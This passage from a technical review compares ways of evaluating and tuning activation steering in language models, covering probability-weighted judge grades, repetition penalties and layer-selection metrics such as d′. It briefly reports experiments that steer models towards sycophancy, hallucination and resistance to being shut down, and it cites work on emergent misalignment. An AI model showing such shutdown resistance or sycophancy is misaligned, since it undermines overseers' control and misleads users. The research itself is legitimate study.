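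The corresponding figure for surprise is −0.30. These calculations are approximate because they use rounded correlations and an assumed spread. But they suggest that the arithmetic mean is close to a measure of non-repetition, and that an objective fitted to it will mostly penalise repetition, whether or not the answer mentions the tower.

The results on 400 prompts support the same conclusion. Basic steering had an average repetition of 0.27, which alone adds 0.81 to the auxiliary cost. An unsteered answer with no repetition would need a surprise below 0.39 (a typical token probability above 0.68) to have as high a cost. Unless the unsteered answers are that predictable, the auxiliary cost is lower without steering than at the best strength in the sweep. Louapre's search avoided this problem because the judge's score took over as soon as an answer succeeded. A search guided by the auxiliary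 cost alone could well have returned to the unsteered model.

The constants also may not apply beyond the data behind them. The correlations pool all steering strengths, from no effect to complete gibberish, so they may not hold among answers at one strength. They describe one feature in one layer of one model. Steering towards a concept that comes up naturally in conversation would raise surprise less than steering towards the Eiffel Tower does, and the link between repetition and fluency would be weaker in a model that fails by writing ungrammatical text instead of looping. Louapre ran the sweep at temperature 1.0 and later found that 0.5 worked better. At a lower temperature a model chooses probable tokens more often, which by itself reduces surprise. If he ran the Bayesian optimisation at 0.5, which he doesn't state, a surprise target fitted at 1.0 would have been too high for the same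 amount of steering.

Most importantly, Louapre didn't run the search without the auxiliary cost. A comparison with the same number of evaluations and several random seeds would have shown whether the cost helped the search find good settings sooner or find better ones. Without that comparison, the marginal gains could mean that the cost guided the search poorly, that the features were redundant, or that the search ended too early. The experiment shows that cheap metrics can correlate strongly with a judge's scores, but not that they improved the search.

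### Lowering repetition directly

Another part of the experiment provides better evidence for repetition. Louapre added a repetition penalty, which makes the model less likely to reuse any token it has already written. The penalty lowers the token's logit, the raw score that the model converts to a probability. With Louapre's factor of 1.1, a token that has already appeared and has a logit of 10 drops to 10 / 1.1 ≈ 9.1, which makes it less probable than a new token with a logit of 9.5.

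With the penalty and the lower temperature of 0.5, 3-gram repetition fell and judged fluency clearly rose, while the concept score and instruction following did not get worse. This is stronger evidence of a direct link between repetition and fluency than the −0.90 correlation in the matrix. In the sweep, both changed because α changed, so they could have moved together without any direct connection. Here fluency improved as repetition fell even though α stayed at 8.5. The stable concept score is also reassuring, because the penalty makes the model less likely to repeat "Eiffel".

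Louapre changed the temperature and the repetition penalty together, so their effects are hard to separate. Lower temperatures usually make loops more likely, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall in repetition. Either change could have improved fluency, since a lower temperature also reduces the improbable tokens that make text awkward. A penalty of 1.1 worked, but a much larger one would push repetition towards zero by keeping the model from reusing common words such as "the", making the text unnatural in a way that the 3-gram metric cannot detect. Wu and colleagues did not use a repetition penalty in AxBench because they thought it often doesn't resemble the way people normally use a model.

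## Continuous scores from the judge's own token probabilities

Louapre needed an auxiliary cost because so many of his answers tied at zero. Judge scores are this coarse partly because researchers usually keep only one grade, either the most probable or one drawn at random, and discard the probabilities the judge computed for all the grades. Keeping those probabilities can give a continuous score from the same call.

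### The expected grade

The expected grade weights each grade s on the scale by P(s), the probability that the judge prints it:

expected grade = Σ s·P(s) / Σ P(s)

Suppose a judge grades two answers for concept on AxBench's scale of 0 to 2.

| Answer | P(0) | P(1) | P(2) | Most probable grade | Expected grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.3 |

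Both answers receive a 1, but their expected grades differ by half a point.

The version of the formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides by Σ P(s), which corrects for probability that the judge gives to tokens other than grades, such as a line break or the word "The". If 20% of the probability for answer B went to such tokens, the sum without the division would be 1.04 instead of 1.3, so the judge's formatting would lower B's score.

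The method comes from Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-Eval*. Their judge writes out the steps for evaluating a criterion such as coherence, then grades the text by those steps. The final score is the average of the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. Eighteen days before they submitted the paper, the Twitter user goodside (2023) had proposed the same average, taken over the five most probable tokens, to break ties between scores from GPT-3.5.

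As goodside pointed out, each grade has to be a single token, which is true for GPT-4o even on a scale of 0 to 100. If the judge puts 60% on a grade of 30 and 40% on a grade of 40, the score is the weighted average, 34. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which studies how narrow fine-tuning can make a model behave badly in general, uses GPT-4o to score alignment and coherence in this way. Gemma models write numbers one digit at a time, so the probability of 85 is the probability of 8 multiplied by the probability of 5 given that 8. A Gemma judge therefore requires a further calculation for every plausible first digit.

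### Agreement with human preferences

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested whether the expected grade (the mean) agrees with people better than the most probable grade (the mode). The test used pairs of answers to the same prompt in which people had marked the better one. There were 2,985 pairs from RewardBench and 1,132 from MT-Bench, where only pairs with unanimous human ratings were included. Four judges graded each answer separately from 1 to 9, both with and without first writing a brief explanation. A judge earned one point for scoring the preferred answer higher and half a point for a tie. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench in percent.

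| Judge | Mode, no explanation | Mean, no explanation | Mode, explanation first | Mean, explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 88.0 | 85.1 | 87.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2 | 79.3 | 69.6 | 72.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.7 | 72.1 | 60.4 | 63.8 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66.0 | 75.2 | 64.3 | 64.6 |

The mean scored higher in all eight of these comparisons, and in 92 of 120 across all the judges, prompt formats and subsets of the data. The gains on MT-Bench were similar when the judges gave no explanation, from 80.5% to 83.2% for GPT-4o and from 71.9% to 81.5% for Llama. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so these are within-group results.

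Nearly all of the mean's advantage comes from ties. When the judges gave no explanation, GPT-4o's most probable grades tied on 17% of the RewardBench pairs, and Llama's tied on 35%. On those pairs, the mean chose the human-preferred answer 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. A tie counts as half a point, so breaking the ties should add about 0.17 × (72 − 50) = 3.7 points for GPT-4o and 0.35 × (69 − 50) = 6.7 points for Llama. The actual gains were 4.0 and 7.1. On the remaining pairs, the mean and the most probable grade were about equally accurate.

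A finer scale didn't have the same effect. When Wang and colleagues let the judges grade from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's most probable grades tied slightly more often (20%) and its accuracy fell by 2.3 points. Llama's grades tied less often (24%) but were no more accurate. These results fit the plateau in Robertson and colleagues' coherence scores. The finer scale didn't improve the mean either, so a short scale is enough for anyone who uses the token probabilities.

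Wang and colleagues also tried a risk-averse mean, which subtracts a penalty that grows with the probability of grades below the average. Its accuracy was 88.4% for GPT-4o and 79.9% for Llama, slightly higher than the plain mean's. It could suit steering, where even a modest probability of a very low fluency grade may be an early sign of broken text.

### Explanations sharpen the distribution

The table also shows that the mean's advantage over the mode is much smaller when the judge gives an explanation before its score. Averaged over the four judges, the advantage fell from 7.4 points to 2.3.

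This happens because a written explanation largely settles the grade. Once the judge has written that an answer barely mentions the concept, a low grade is almost certain to follow. Several explanations may have been probable beforehand, but the grade token's probabilities reflect only the one the judge wrote. Wang and colleagues found that writing an explanation first reduced the standard deviation of the grade distribution from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale's length for GPT-4o, and from 0.101 to 0.060 for Llama.

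AxBench's judge has to write an explanation before each grade, so adding probability weighting to the existing prompts would probably gain little. Removing the explanation would restore the spread, but it would also change the measurement, and the evidence on whether to remove it is mixed. *A Closer Look into Using Large Language Models for Automatic Evaluation* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) found that asking ChatGPT to explain its ratings consistently improved their correlation with human ratings. The two findings are compatible if explanations help a judge whose probabilities are unavailable, as ChatGPT's were in early 2023. GPT-4o's results fit this account: an explanation raised the accuracy of its mode by about a point on both datasets and made little difference to its mean. The smaller judges' results fit less well, because on RewardBench an explanation lowered the accuracy of even their modes.

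Another option is to sample several explanations and average the grades that follow them, which keeps the benefit of reasoning and recovers the lost uncertainty. This multiplies the compute required, and Wang and colleagues didn't test it.

### TrustJudge and lost information

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, address a different problem, which is that judges contradict themselves. A judge may grade answer X above answer Y, then prefer Y when it sees the two side by side. They attribute this to the information lost in reducing a whole distribution to one grade, and they prove that two distributions can share a discrete score but have different expected grades, as answers A and B above do. The proof shows only that such cases exist. The expected grade also loses information, since a judge that is certain of a 1 and a judge split evenly between 0 and 2 both give an expected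 grade of 1.

*TrustJudge* has the judge grade on a finer scale, usually 100 points instead of the original 5, and takes the expected grade under the judge's token probabilities. Its test set contains about 10,800 pairs of answers to questions from MT-Bench and ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult user queries. The conflict ratio is the share of pairs on which the scores disagree with the judge's direct comparison, including pairs that only one of the two methods rates as a tie.

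| Judge | Printed grade | Probability-weighted, as in G-Eval | TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.65% | 29.50% | 29.15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.73% | 25.31% | 23.75% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.32% | 15.77% | 14.89% |
| GPT-4o | 27.95% | 23.18% | 22.60% |

The headline result is that the ratio drops from 23.32% to 14.89% with the 70-billion-parameter judge. Plain probability weighting, the 2023 method, already lowers it to 15.77%, which is 90% of the improvement. With the other judges, it achieves between 74% and 95% of the improvement.

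Part of the drop also comes simply from breaking ties. If two answers tie on the printed grade and the direct comparison has a winner, the pair counts as a conflict. Breaking tied grades with a coin flip would remove half of these conflicts without adding any information, though it would create new ones where the direct comparison was also a tie. The *TrustJudge* baselines don't include a coin flip, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement reflects better measurement. A low conflict ratio also doesn't make a judge right, because a judge that favours long answers in both its grades and its comparisons will be consistent but wrong.

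On the five-point scale, TrustJudge's score was closer to the human-checked reference than the printed grade was in only 45% to 57% of cases, depending on the judge, about what chance would give. This test is somewhat unfair to decimal scores if the references are whole numbers, because a printed 4 can match a reference of 4 exactly and a 3.8 cannot. The result still suggests that the method improves the ordering of answers more than the accuracy of individual scores.

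The published formula is a problem for anyone implementing the method because it exponentiates the probabilities themselves. The exponential of a number between 0 and 1 lies between 1 and 2.72, so the resulting distribution is close to uniform. On a five-point scale, a judge that is certain of a 5 would get an expected grade of 3.5. The accompanying text describes converting probabilities to logits first, so the experiments may well have used a different formula. Dividing each probability by the sum of the probabilities avoids the problem.

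*TrustJudge* also includes a rare test of such scores in training. The experiment used judge scores to pick preferred and rejected answers, then trained two models on the pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. Compared with printed five-point grades, weighted 100-point scores raised the win rate on AlpacaEval from 20.9% to 24.2% for a Llama model and from 15.1% to 18.8% for a Qwen model. Correcting for answer length shrank the gains to 1.4 and 1.7 percentage points, which could easily be noise with 805 test questions.

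### Classifiers read the same way

A text classifier can also produce an expected grade. It assigns a probability to each of its labels, and if the labels have an order, a researcher can number them and take the probability-weighted average. Such classifiers are often small enough to score thousands of answers in the time a large language model judge takes to score a few.

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, used a probability-weighted score to test a repair for steering. They trained a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into realistic data, on a billion activations from a language model. After steering, they add some noise to the activation and let the diffusion model remove it, which moves the activation back towards values that occur naturally. Their main experiments score the results with an LLM judge. In a further experiment,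 they steered Llama 3.1 8B towards positive or negative sentiment and scored the answers with a five-label sentiment classifier. They numbered the labels 1 to 5 and averaged them, weighted by probability. For negative sentiment, they reversed the scale by subtracting the score from 6. They measured fluency by how surprising the text was, given the prompt.

These cheaper scores let them use 1,000 prompts, ten times as many as in their judged sentiment experiment. At a given level of sentiment, the repair gave more fluent text than difference-in-means steering alone, in both directions. The LLM judge had also favoured the repair, but this doesn't show how closely the two sets of scores agree on individual answers. A surprise score can also fail to flag repetitive text, and one of the failed SAE-steered answers that Luo and colleagues print repeats a single phrase.

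Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, rejected log probability as a quality score partly for this reason. They steer a model with a random vector to leave a hidden signature in its text, so the strength must be high enough for a detector to find the signature and low enough to leave the text intact. To set it, they used a classifier from NVIDIA's toolkit for curating training data, which labels text as low, medium or high quality:

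quality = 0 × P(low) + 0.5 × P(medium) + 1 × P(high)

At the chosen strength, average quality rose by 3.8% on news articles and fell by 0.9% on answers to everyday questions. Ardoin and colleagues describe the damage as negligible, but the second average combines large changes in opposite directions. On the everyday questions, quality rose from 0.65 to 0.75 for Llama 3.1 8B and fell from 0.55 to 0.48 for Ministral 3 8B. The perplexity of Ministral's answers (the exponential of average surprise) more than doubled, from 8.1 to 18.0. The researchers inspected these answers and found no disruption of meaning. But Ministral also lost about 6% of its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, compared with at most 2% for the Llama models. The changes in quality, perplexity and accuracy suggest that steering did harm Ministral.

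The classifier also gives lower scores to text with markdown formatting, whatever its content. Ardoin and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that comparing steered with unsteered text cancels the bias. The bias cancels only if steering doesn't change the formatting. If steering makes a model use fewer headings and bullet points, measured quality goes up even though the content is no better, which is one possible explanation for Llama's improvement.

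### Coarseness, cost and access

Expected grades help a steering search mainly because fewer answers tie at zero. Suppose an answer has instruct and fluency grades of 2 but never clearly mentions the concept. With printed grades, its harmonic mean is 0. If the expected concept grade is 0.05, the harmonic mean is 3 / (20 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.14, and if slightly more steering raises that grade to 0.10, the harmonic mean rises to 0.27. The optimiser can use this increase to move in the right direction. Using the expected grade also removes the randomness of drawing a grade.

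It still provides no gradient with respect to steering strength, because the steered model's own choice of tokens remains a discrete step.

The number of judge calls also stays the same, so a sweep of 110 settings still needs 10,560 calls. Having the judge write only a grade, without an explanation, would cut the cost of each call by about half, because output accounts for half the bill under the earlier assumption of 400 tokens in and 100 out. Using a smaller judge may be a more important saving. On MT-Bench, the mean from Llama 3.1 8B was slightly more accurate than the most probable grade from GPT-4o (81.5% against 80.5%), although Llama was well behind on RewardBench.

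Some variants need more judge calls. In *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (2025), the judge compares each text with five synthetic examples, one for each grade from 1 to 5. Each example adds its grade times the probability of "better" to the text's score and subtracts its grade times the probability of "worse". A text that is clearly level with the third example scores 1 + 2 − 4 − 5 = −6, one level with the fourth scores 1, and one level with the fifth scores 10. The gaps widen towards the top, which could help separate good answers, but the example sweep would need 52,800 calls.

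These scores require the judge's token probabilities, which many chat services don't provide or make awkward to obtain, as Bhayani notes in *G-Eval, Explained*. The workaround is to sample the grade repeatedly and average. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) does this with 20 runs per answer at temperature 1. For answer B above, 20 samples would estimate the expected grade of 1.3 with a standard error of 0.14, which is precise enough to separate it from answer A most of the time but not from an answer at 1.2. At 20 samples per answer, the example sweep would need 211,200 gradings. With an open-weight judge, anyone who runs the model can read its probabilities directly.

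### Information or miscalibration

A judge's probabilities show how likely it is to print each token, which may differ from how likely a careful person would be to give each grade. So in principle, a difference between 0.8 and 1.3 could reflect nothing about the answers. The tied pairs are the best evidence that such differences usually do reflect something about them. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that the mean chose the human-preferred answer in 72% and 69% of these pairs, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the decimals were noise.

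Their results also include a case where using the probabilities lowered accuracy. When Prometheus 2 7B chose the better of two MT-Bench answers without giving an explanation, its accuracy was 43.0% using its most probable verdicts and 33.4% using its probabilities. The study presents each pair in both orders, so a judge whose verdict changes with the order produces a tie. The probabilities broke many of those ties in favour of the answer that people liked less, so using them helps only if the judge's slight preferences tend to match people's.

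Overconfidence alone is less harmful, because if a judge is choosing between two neighbouring grades and exaggerates its confidence to the same degree every time, the expected grades are too extreme but stay in the right order. The larger risk is an error that depends on something other than quality, such as the classifier's dislike of markdown. The original *G-Eval* paper warns that LLM-based scores may favour text written by language models, and that a model trained on such scores could reinforce its own habits. Probability weighting preserves these biases and makes them easier to exploit during optimisation, because a small increase in a favoured feature produces a small increase in the score.

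The harmonic mean adds another difficulty because it is most sensitive to grades near zero. With the other two grades at 2, raising the expected concept grade from 0.01 to 0.05 increases the harmonic mean almost fivefold, from 0.03 to 0.14. A search that starts from the unsteered model would depend on these small probabilities. Accuracy on RewardBench is little evidence of how well a judge estimates them, because the benchmark's pairs were not chosen to test whether a judge can tell a 1% chance of a mention from a 5% chance.

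Before relying on the decimals in the expected grade, a researcher can test them by collecting pairs of answers to the same prompt that received the same printed grade, and asking people which answer is better without showing them the scores. If people prefer the answer with the higher expected grade in 70 of 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 79%, which excludes the 50% expected by chance. The pairs should come from the part of the sweep where the search will use the decimals, since a judge that can separate two fluent answers may still do no better than chance when the concept is barely present.

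## Choosing layers and features from activations before steering

Expected grades get more information out of each judge call, but a search still has to generate and judge answers at every setting it tries. A few metrics can rule out settings before the model generates any text. Most of them use only the activations already collected to build the steering vector, so they take almost no extra compute. None is accurate enough to pick the final setting, but they can greatly reduce the number of settings the judge has to compare.

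### Separation along the steering vector

A difference-in-means vector should work best at a layer where positive and negative activations are far apart relative to the spread within each group. The discriminability index d′ measures this separation. Joschka Braun and colleagues brought d′ into steering research to predict which sets of examples would yield a useful vector at one fixed layer. Hundia and colleagues use it to choose the layer.

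The calculation starts by giving each training activation a position κ on the line through the two group averages:

κ = 2 (a − μ)·v / ‖v‖²

Here a is the activation, v is the steering vector and μ is the midpoint between the two averages. The factor of 2 puts the negative average at −1 and the positive average at +1. The index is the distance between the averages divided by the typical spread within a group:

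d′ = |mean(κ⁺) − mean(κ⁻)| / √(½(var(κ⁺) + var(κ⁻)))

Suppose the positive activations are (2.5, 0) and (3.5, 2), and the negative ones are (0.5, 3) and (1.5, −1). The averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), so v = (2, 0) and μ = (2, 1). The positive activations have κ values of 0.5 and 1.5, and the negative ones have −1.5 and −0.5. Each group has a variance of 0.25, so d′ = 2/√0.25 = 4. The second coordinates vary a lot but do not affect κ, because v has no component in that direction. If both groups are normally distributed with equal variance, a cut at the midpoint misclassifies about 2% of activations when d′ is 4 and 16% when it is 2.

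The numerator is always 2, so d′ depends only on the spread within the groups relative to the distance between them. This makes it comparable between layers even though activation norms grow in later ones. It doesn't depend on the steering strength α, so it is useful for ranking layers but not for choosing α.

### From 110 runs to 15

Hundia and colleagues first tested d′ on multiple-choice questions with two answers, only one of which shows the behaviour. They tested five behaviours (sycophancy, hallucination, corrigibility, a preference for small immediate rewards and resistance to being shut down) in three models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B). For each behaviour in each model, they steered at the three layers with the highest d′, using all five strengths, which takes 15 runs instead of the 110 in the full sweep. They chose the best combination of layer and strength on 50 validation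 questions and measured it on 50 test questions.

Their measure of success is the share of the best available gain that the shortlist recovers:

share = (selected − unsteered) / (best − unsteered)

Steering Gemma towards corrigibility, for example, raised the rate of corrigible answers from 44% to 84% with the shortlist and to 92% with the full sweep, so the shortlist recovered 40 of the 48 percentage points gained, or 83%. Across all behaviours and models, the median share recovered was 97% with the shortlist and 83% with only the highest-ranked layer, which takes 5 runs.

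Recovery varied widely around the median. By the published accuracies, the three-layer shortlist recovered the whole gain in 7 of the 15 cases and 75% or less in 5. The worst case was sycophancy in Llama, where the shortlist lowered the rate from 86% to 82% and the full sweep raised it to 88%, a recovery of −200%. On 50 questions, those changes amount to two answers lost and one gained. The share recovered is unstable whenever the full sweep gains little, which is a good reason to report the median.

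For open-ended answers, Hundia and colleagues built new vectors from 128 pairs of answers per behaviour. One system prompt told the model to show the behaviour and another told it to do the opposite. GPT-4o mini then judged the steered answers. How well d′ worked depended on which tokens the activations came from.

| Activations used to build the vector | Highest d′ found | Median gain recovered, top layer | Median gain recovered, top three layers |
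|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the answer's tokens | 6.9 | 89% | 100% |
| Last token of the prompt, before the answer | 29.3 | 80% | 99% |
| Last token of the answer | 4.0 | 33% | 90% |

The prompt-only vectors have by far the highest d′, but d′ identifies their best layer less reliably than it does for the averaged vectors. This is probably because all the positive activations follow one system prompt and all the negative ones follow another, so the two groups would separate cleanly even if the difference had little effect on the answer. d′ can therefore be used to rank layers for one method of building the vector, but it is unreliable for comparing methods.

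With 32 validation prompts, 15 runs produce 480 answers instead of 3,520. At the speeds Robertson and colleagues measured for their Gemma models, generating them would take about 19 minutes instead of 2 hours and 20 minutes. With three grades per answer, judge calls fall from 10,560 to 1,440.

### Fluency needs its own check

The activations used to compute d′ come from an unsteered model, so they do not show whether strong steering will break the text. The behaviour score may also miss this. Gemma's degenerate corrigibility answer opened with "I'm ready to give it a go!" and then kept repeating one question. Its grade of +3 converts to 0.8 on Hundia and colleagues' 0-to-1 reporting scale, while the unsteered model averages 0.59. A search that maximised only the behaviour score would therefore treat this answer as a clear improvement.

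To prevent this, they kept a combination of layer and strength only if more than 28 of its 32 answers had a fluency grade of at least 1. For the preference for immediate rewards, eight layers of Llama had no acceptable strength with vectors built from the last token of the answer. They say the exact threshold probably matters little, because most settings produced either very few broken answers or a large majority of them, but they didn't formally test other thresholds.

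### How strong the evidence for d′ is

Hundia and colleagues don't compare d′ with layers picked at random, which could also reach a median recovery near 100%. If 5 of the 22 layers are about as good as the best one, three random layers will include at least one of the 5 in 56% of cases, which is enough to bring the median close to 100%. The results for a single layer are better evidence for d′, since a random layer would reach a similar median only if about half of all layers worked nearly as well as the best.

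Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) did compare their chosen layers with random ones in *TOPOSTEER*, and the result is much less favourable. They steered five Llama and Qwen models on six multiple-choice persona tasks, choosing the layer by the ratio of between-group scatter to total scatter along the steering vector. For groups of equal size this ratio equals d′²/(d′² + 4), so on the same activations it would rank layers as d′ does. The chosen layer beat a random layer in only two of the five models. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, steering at the chosen layer lowered the average probability of the target answer from 64.3% to 61.1%.

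The two results conflict less than they appear to. Nguyen and colleagues used a fixed strength of 1 and accepted the top-ranked layer without testing it. Hundia and colleagues tried five strengths, dropped the earliest layers in advance, and used validation data to choose among the top three. Their procedure can work even if the metric often ranks the best layer second or third.

Researchers also disagree about what makes a layer good. Nguyen and colleagues take the difference between the positive and negative activation for each pair of examples, and score a layer by the length of the shortest tree that connects all these differences. The tree is longer when the differences vary more. They prove that if the group averages stay fixed and the variation grows, this score rises while discriminability falls, so the two can rank layers in opposite orders. Choosing layers by this score gave a better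 layer than choosing by discriminability in three of the five models, an equally good layer in one, and a layer that was worse by less than 0.1 percentage points in the other. This is modest evidence that a layer's quality depends on more than how cleanly it separates positive from negative activations.

### Projection fails on single answers

If κ shows where a training text lies between the two groups, it might also show whether a steered answer has the target behaviour, which would remove the need for a judge. Hundia and colleagues tested this by steering at the layer with the highest d′, generating an answer, and running it through the model again without steering. They classified the answer as showing the behaviour if its κ was above zero. They measured agreement with the true label using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect prediction and around 0 for guessing.

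In multiple choice, κ was an accurate check on single answers when the training groups were well separated. The coefficient was between 0.92 and 1.00 for hallucination, corrigibility and immediate reward, whose highest d′ values were 5 to 10. It was between −0.07 and 0.30 for sycophancy and resistance to shutdown, whose highest d′ values were 1.7 to 2.5.

This didn't carry over to open-ended answers, even when d′ was high. With prompt-only vectors, sycophancy had a d′ of at least 14 in every model, but the coefficients were −0.06, 0.12 and 0.13. With about 30 answers, guessing can produce a coefficient of up to 0.36 in either direction. Most of the 1.00 scores in the published results come from cases where every steered answer had the behaviour. The coefficient is undefined in those cases, so Hundia and colleagues report accuracy instead, which doesn't measure how well κ separates successes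 from failures.

Part of the problem may be the use of zero as the cut-off for κ. Several coefficients are exactly 0.00, the conventional value when every answer falls on the same side of the cut-off. Zero is the midpoint of the training activations, and generated text may fall well to one side of it. Ranking the answers by κ would need no cut-off, but the published test uses only the sign of κ. The coefficient was often much higher at the best layer, reaching 1.00 for hallucination in Gemma, but finding that layer requires the judge scores that κ was supposed to replace.

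### Agreement on a direction

Robertson and colleagues choose layers by whether individual examples give similar directions for the concept. They use five pairs of contrasting instructions, one asking for the concept and the other discouraging it, and apply each pair to 100 questions. This gives 500 difference vectors at every layer. They record activations at the prompt boundary, the last token before the model starts its answer.

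Prompt-boundary alignment is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of these difference vectors. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If three differences point along (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the pairwise similarities are 1, 0 and 0, and the alignment is 1/3. The two metrics can rank layers differently because alignment does not depend on the lengths of the vectors, while d′ depends on the spread along the line between the groups.

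Robertson and colleagues choose layers by measuring alignment at the prompt boundary, because they found that alignment computed over the answers usually missed the most effective layers. They build the steering vector from activations averaged over the answer's tokens, because vectors built that way steer better.

They tested the metric in their 50-trial tree-structured Parzen search, for 20 concepts in three models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. The search chose from nine steering strengths. One version could use any layer, and the other could use only the 15 layers with the highest alignment. Restricting the layers cut the average number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best utility (the mean of the concept and coherence scores) from 13.7 to 8.2, which they report as a 39.8% reduction. The best utility changed by 0.16 points out of 100 on average.

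At 100 answers and 200 grades per trial, 5.5 fewer trials save 550 answers and 1,100 grades. But nobody knows the best utility until the search is over, so a researcher who always runs 50 trials saves nothing. To benefit, they have to choose a smaller number of trials in advance and accept that some concepts will need more, since the number needed varies with standard deviations of 10.7 and 8.0 trials. The measure also compares each run with its own best result, so if the restriction excludes the best layers, the target is lower and easier to reach.

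The restriction noticeably hurt 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points. For the Golden Gate Bridge concept in Gemma 2 2B, alignment peaked in the early layers, but the best settings were at layers 24 and 25. The alignment profiles at the prompt boundary and over the answer were almost uncorrelated across layers (−0.05). Robertson and colleagues therefore suggest searching the top 15 layers from both profiles when that correlation is below 0.2. This reduced the failures from eight to four, but it was tested on the same 60 combinations that had revealed the problem.

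It is also unclear how much of the saving requires a separate metric for each concept. The best setting lay between layers 28 and 34 for 16 of the 20 concepts in Gemma 3 27B, and between layers 14 and 19 for 15 of the 20 in Gemma 2 2B. Searching only a band in the middle of the network would also have excluded most of the useless layers, although these bands are easy to choose only in hindsight. The published comparison is with a search over all layers, so it doesn't show how much a per-concept metric saves beyond what a fixed band would.

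### Concepts that change direction between questions

Some concepts are hard to steer even at a good layer. Robertson and colleagues explain part of this with concept granularity, which compares the agreement among difference vectors for the same question with the agreement among all of them:

granularity = average similarity within a question / average similarity over all pairs

If the average similarity is 0.6 within questions and 0.5 overall, granularity is 1.2. The instructions then give similar directions for the same question, but the direction changes from one question to the next, so a single steering vector has to be a compromise. A value near 1 means the direction is about as consistent between questions as within them. Across the three models, values ranged from 0.73 to 1.30, and specific subjects such as the Golden Gate Bridge tended to score higher than broad styles such as hedging.

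Granularity correlated at −0.46 with the best utility and at 0.44 (Pearson's r; Spearman's ρ is 0.37) with the number of trials needed to reach 95% of that utility. Correlations of this size account for about a fifth of the variance, which is enough to suggest a larger search budget for some concepts but not to predict the result for any one of them.

These correlations pool 60 combinations of model and concept, so they could simply reflect differences between the models. Gemma 3 27B, for example, tends to have both lower granularity and higher utility. But the relationship also appears within each model. Calculated from the published tables, Spearman's ρ between granularity and best utility is −0.38 for Gemma 3 27B, −0.45 for Llama and −0.51 for Gemma 2 2B. Each estimate is rough because there are only 20 concepts per model.

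Some of the remaining variation comes from the judge. In Gemma 3 27B, apathy had the lowest utility of any concept, at 74.2, even though its granularity was only 0.82. Answers prompted to show apathy also had an average coherence of only 45.5, while most other concepts scored above 75. The judge seems to rate apathetic answers that barely engage with the question as incoherent, whether the model was steered or prompted. A metric based on activations cannot predict a conflict between the judge's two criteria.

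Diagnostics of this kind may not transfer between models either. In Gemma 3 27B, variation in the lengths of the difference vectors correlated at 0.65 with the benefit of scaling them to equal length before averaging. The relationship didn't generalise to the other two models, so Robertson and colleagues recommend equal lengths by default only for Gemma 3 27B.

### Interpretable SAE features often steer badly

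Researchers who steer with an SAE must choose a feature as well as a strength, and the natural choice is a feature with a clear meaning. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested how well interpretability predicts steering performance. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five architectures and six sparsity levels (the number of features active at once).

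Their interpretability score uses an LLM judge to describe features, not to grade steered text. The judge reads 15 passages that activate a feature and writes a description. It then uses the description to predict which of 14 other passages activate the feature, and the score is the share of correct predictions. Scoring took 8 to 12 minutes per SAE, compared with 15 to 23 hours and about $5 in judge fees for the AxBench steering test.

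Across the 90 SAEs, interpretability and steering score had a rank correlation of 0.298 (Kendall's τb, which corrects for ties). Ignoring ties, this means that the more interpretable of two SAEs is also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Sparsity accounts for some of the correlation. Among SAEs with the same sparsity, the average τb was only 0.17, and its confidence interval included zero.

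A more direct test is to select features by the metric and see whether steering improves. When Wang and colleagues steered with only the most interpretable 10% of features in each SAE, the average steering score fell by 35% in Gemma 2 2B and 19% in Gemma 2 9B, and rose by 10% in Qwen 2.5 3B. So despite the weak positive correlation across SAEs, choosing the most interpretable features within an SAE did not reliably improve steering. A feature may reliably activate on mentions of cake but have little effect on what the model writes next.

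### Measuring a feature's effect on the next token

Two other metrics measure that influence by amplifying the feature and checking how next-token probabilities change. This takes one short forward pass per feature, plus one without amplification for comparison, and the model doesn't have to write an answer.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov proposed the output score in 2025. It starts from a set M of tokens that represent the feature, found by converting its direction directly into token scores. As Wang and colleagues define it, the support for these tokens is

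P(M) = (1 − best rank in M / vocabulary size) × highest probability in M

and the output score is P(M) with the feature amplified minus P(M) without it. Suppose the vocabulary has 256,000 tokens. The most probable token in M starts at rank 2,560 with a probability of 0.0001, and amplifying the feature moves it to rank 3 with a probability of 0.05. Support rises from about 0.0001 to 0.05, so the output score is roughly 0.05. The rank term is close to 1 for any token near the top, so the score is mostly the increase in probability.

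Wang and colleagues propose the change in token confidence instead. For the k most probable next tokens, they calculate

C = −(1/k) Σ log p

and subtract the value without the feature from the value with it. Despite the name, a higher C means less confidence. They use k = 1, so only the probability of the top token matters. If amplifying a feature raises it from 0.30 to 0.60, the change is −ln 0.60 + ln 0.30 = −0.69. If the feature lowers it to 0.05, the change is +1.79. They measure this after the neutral opening "From my experience," and look for features with large changes in either direction.

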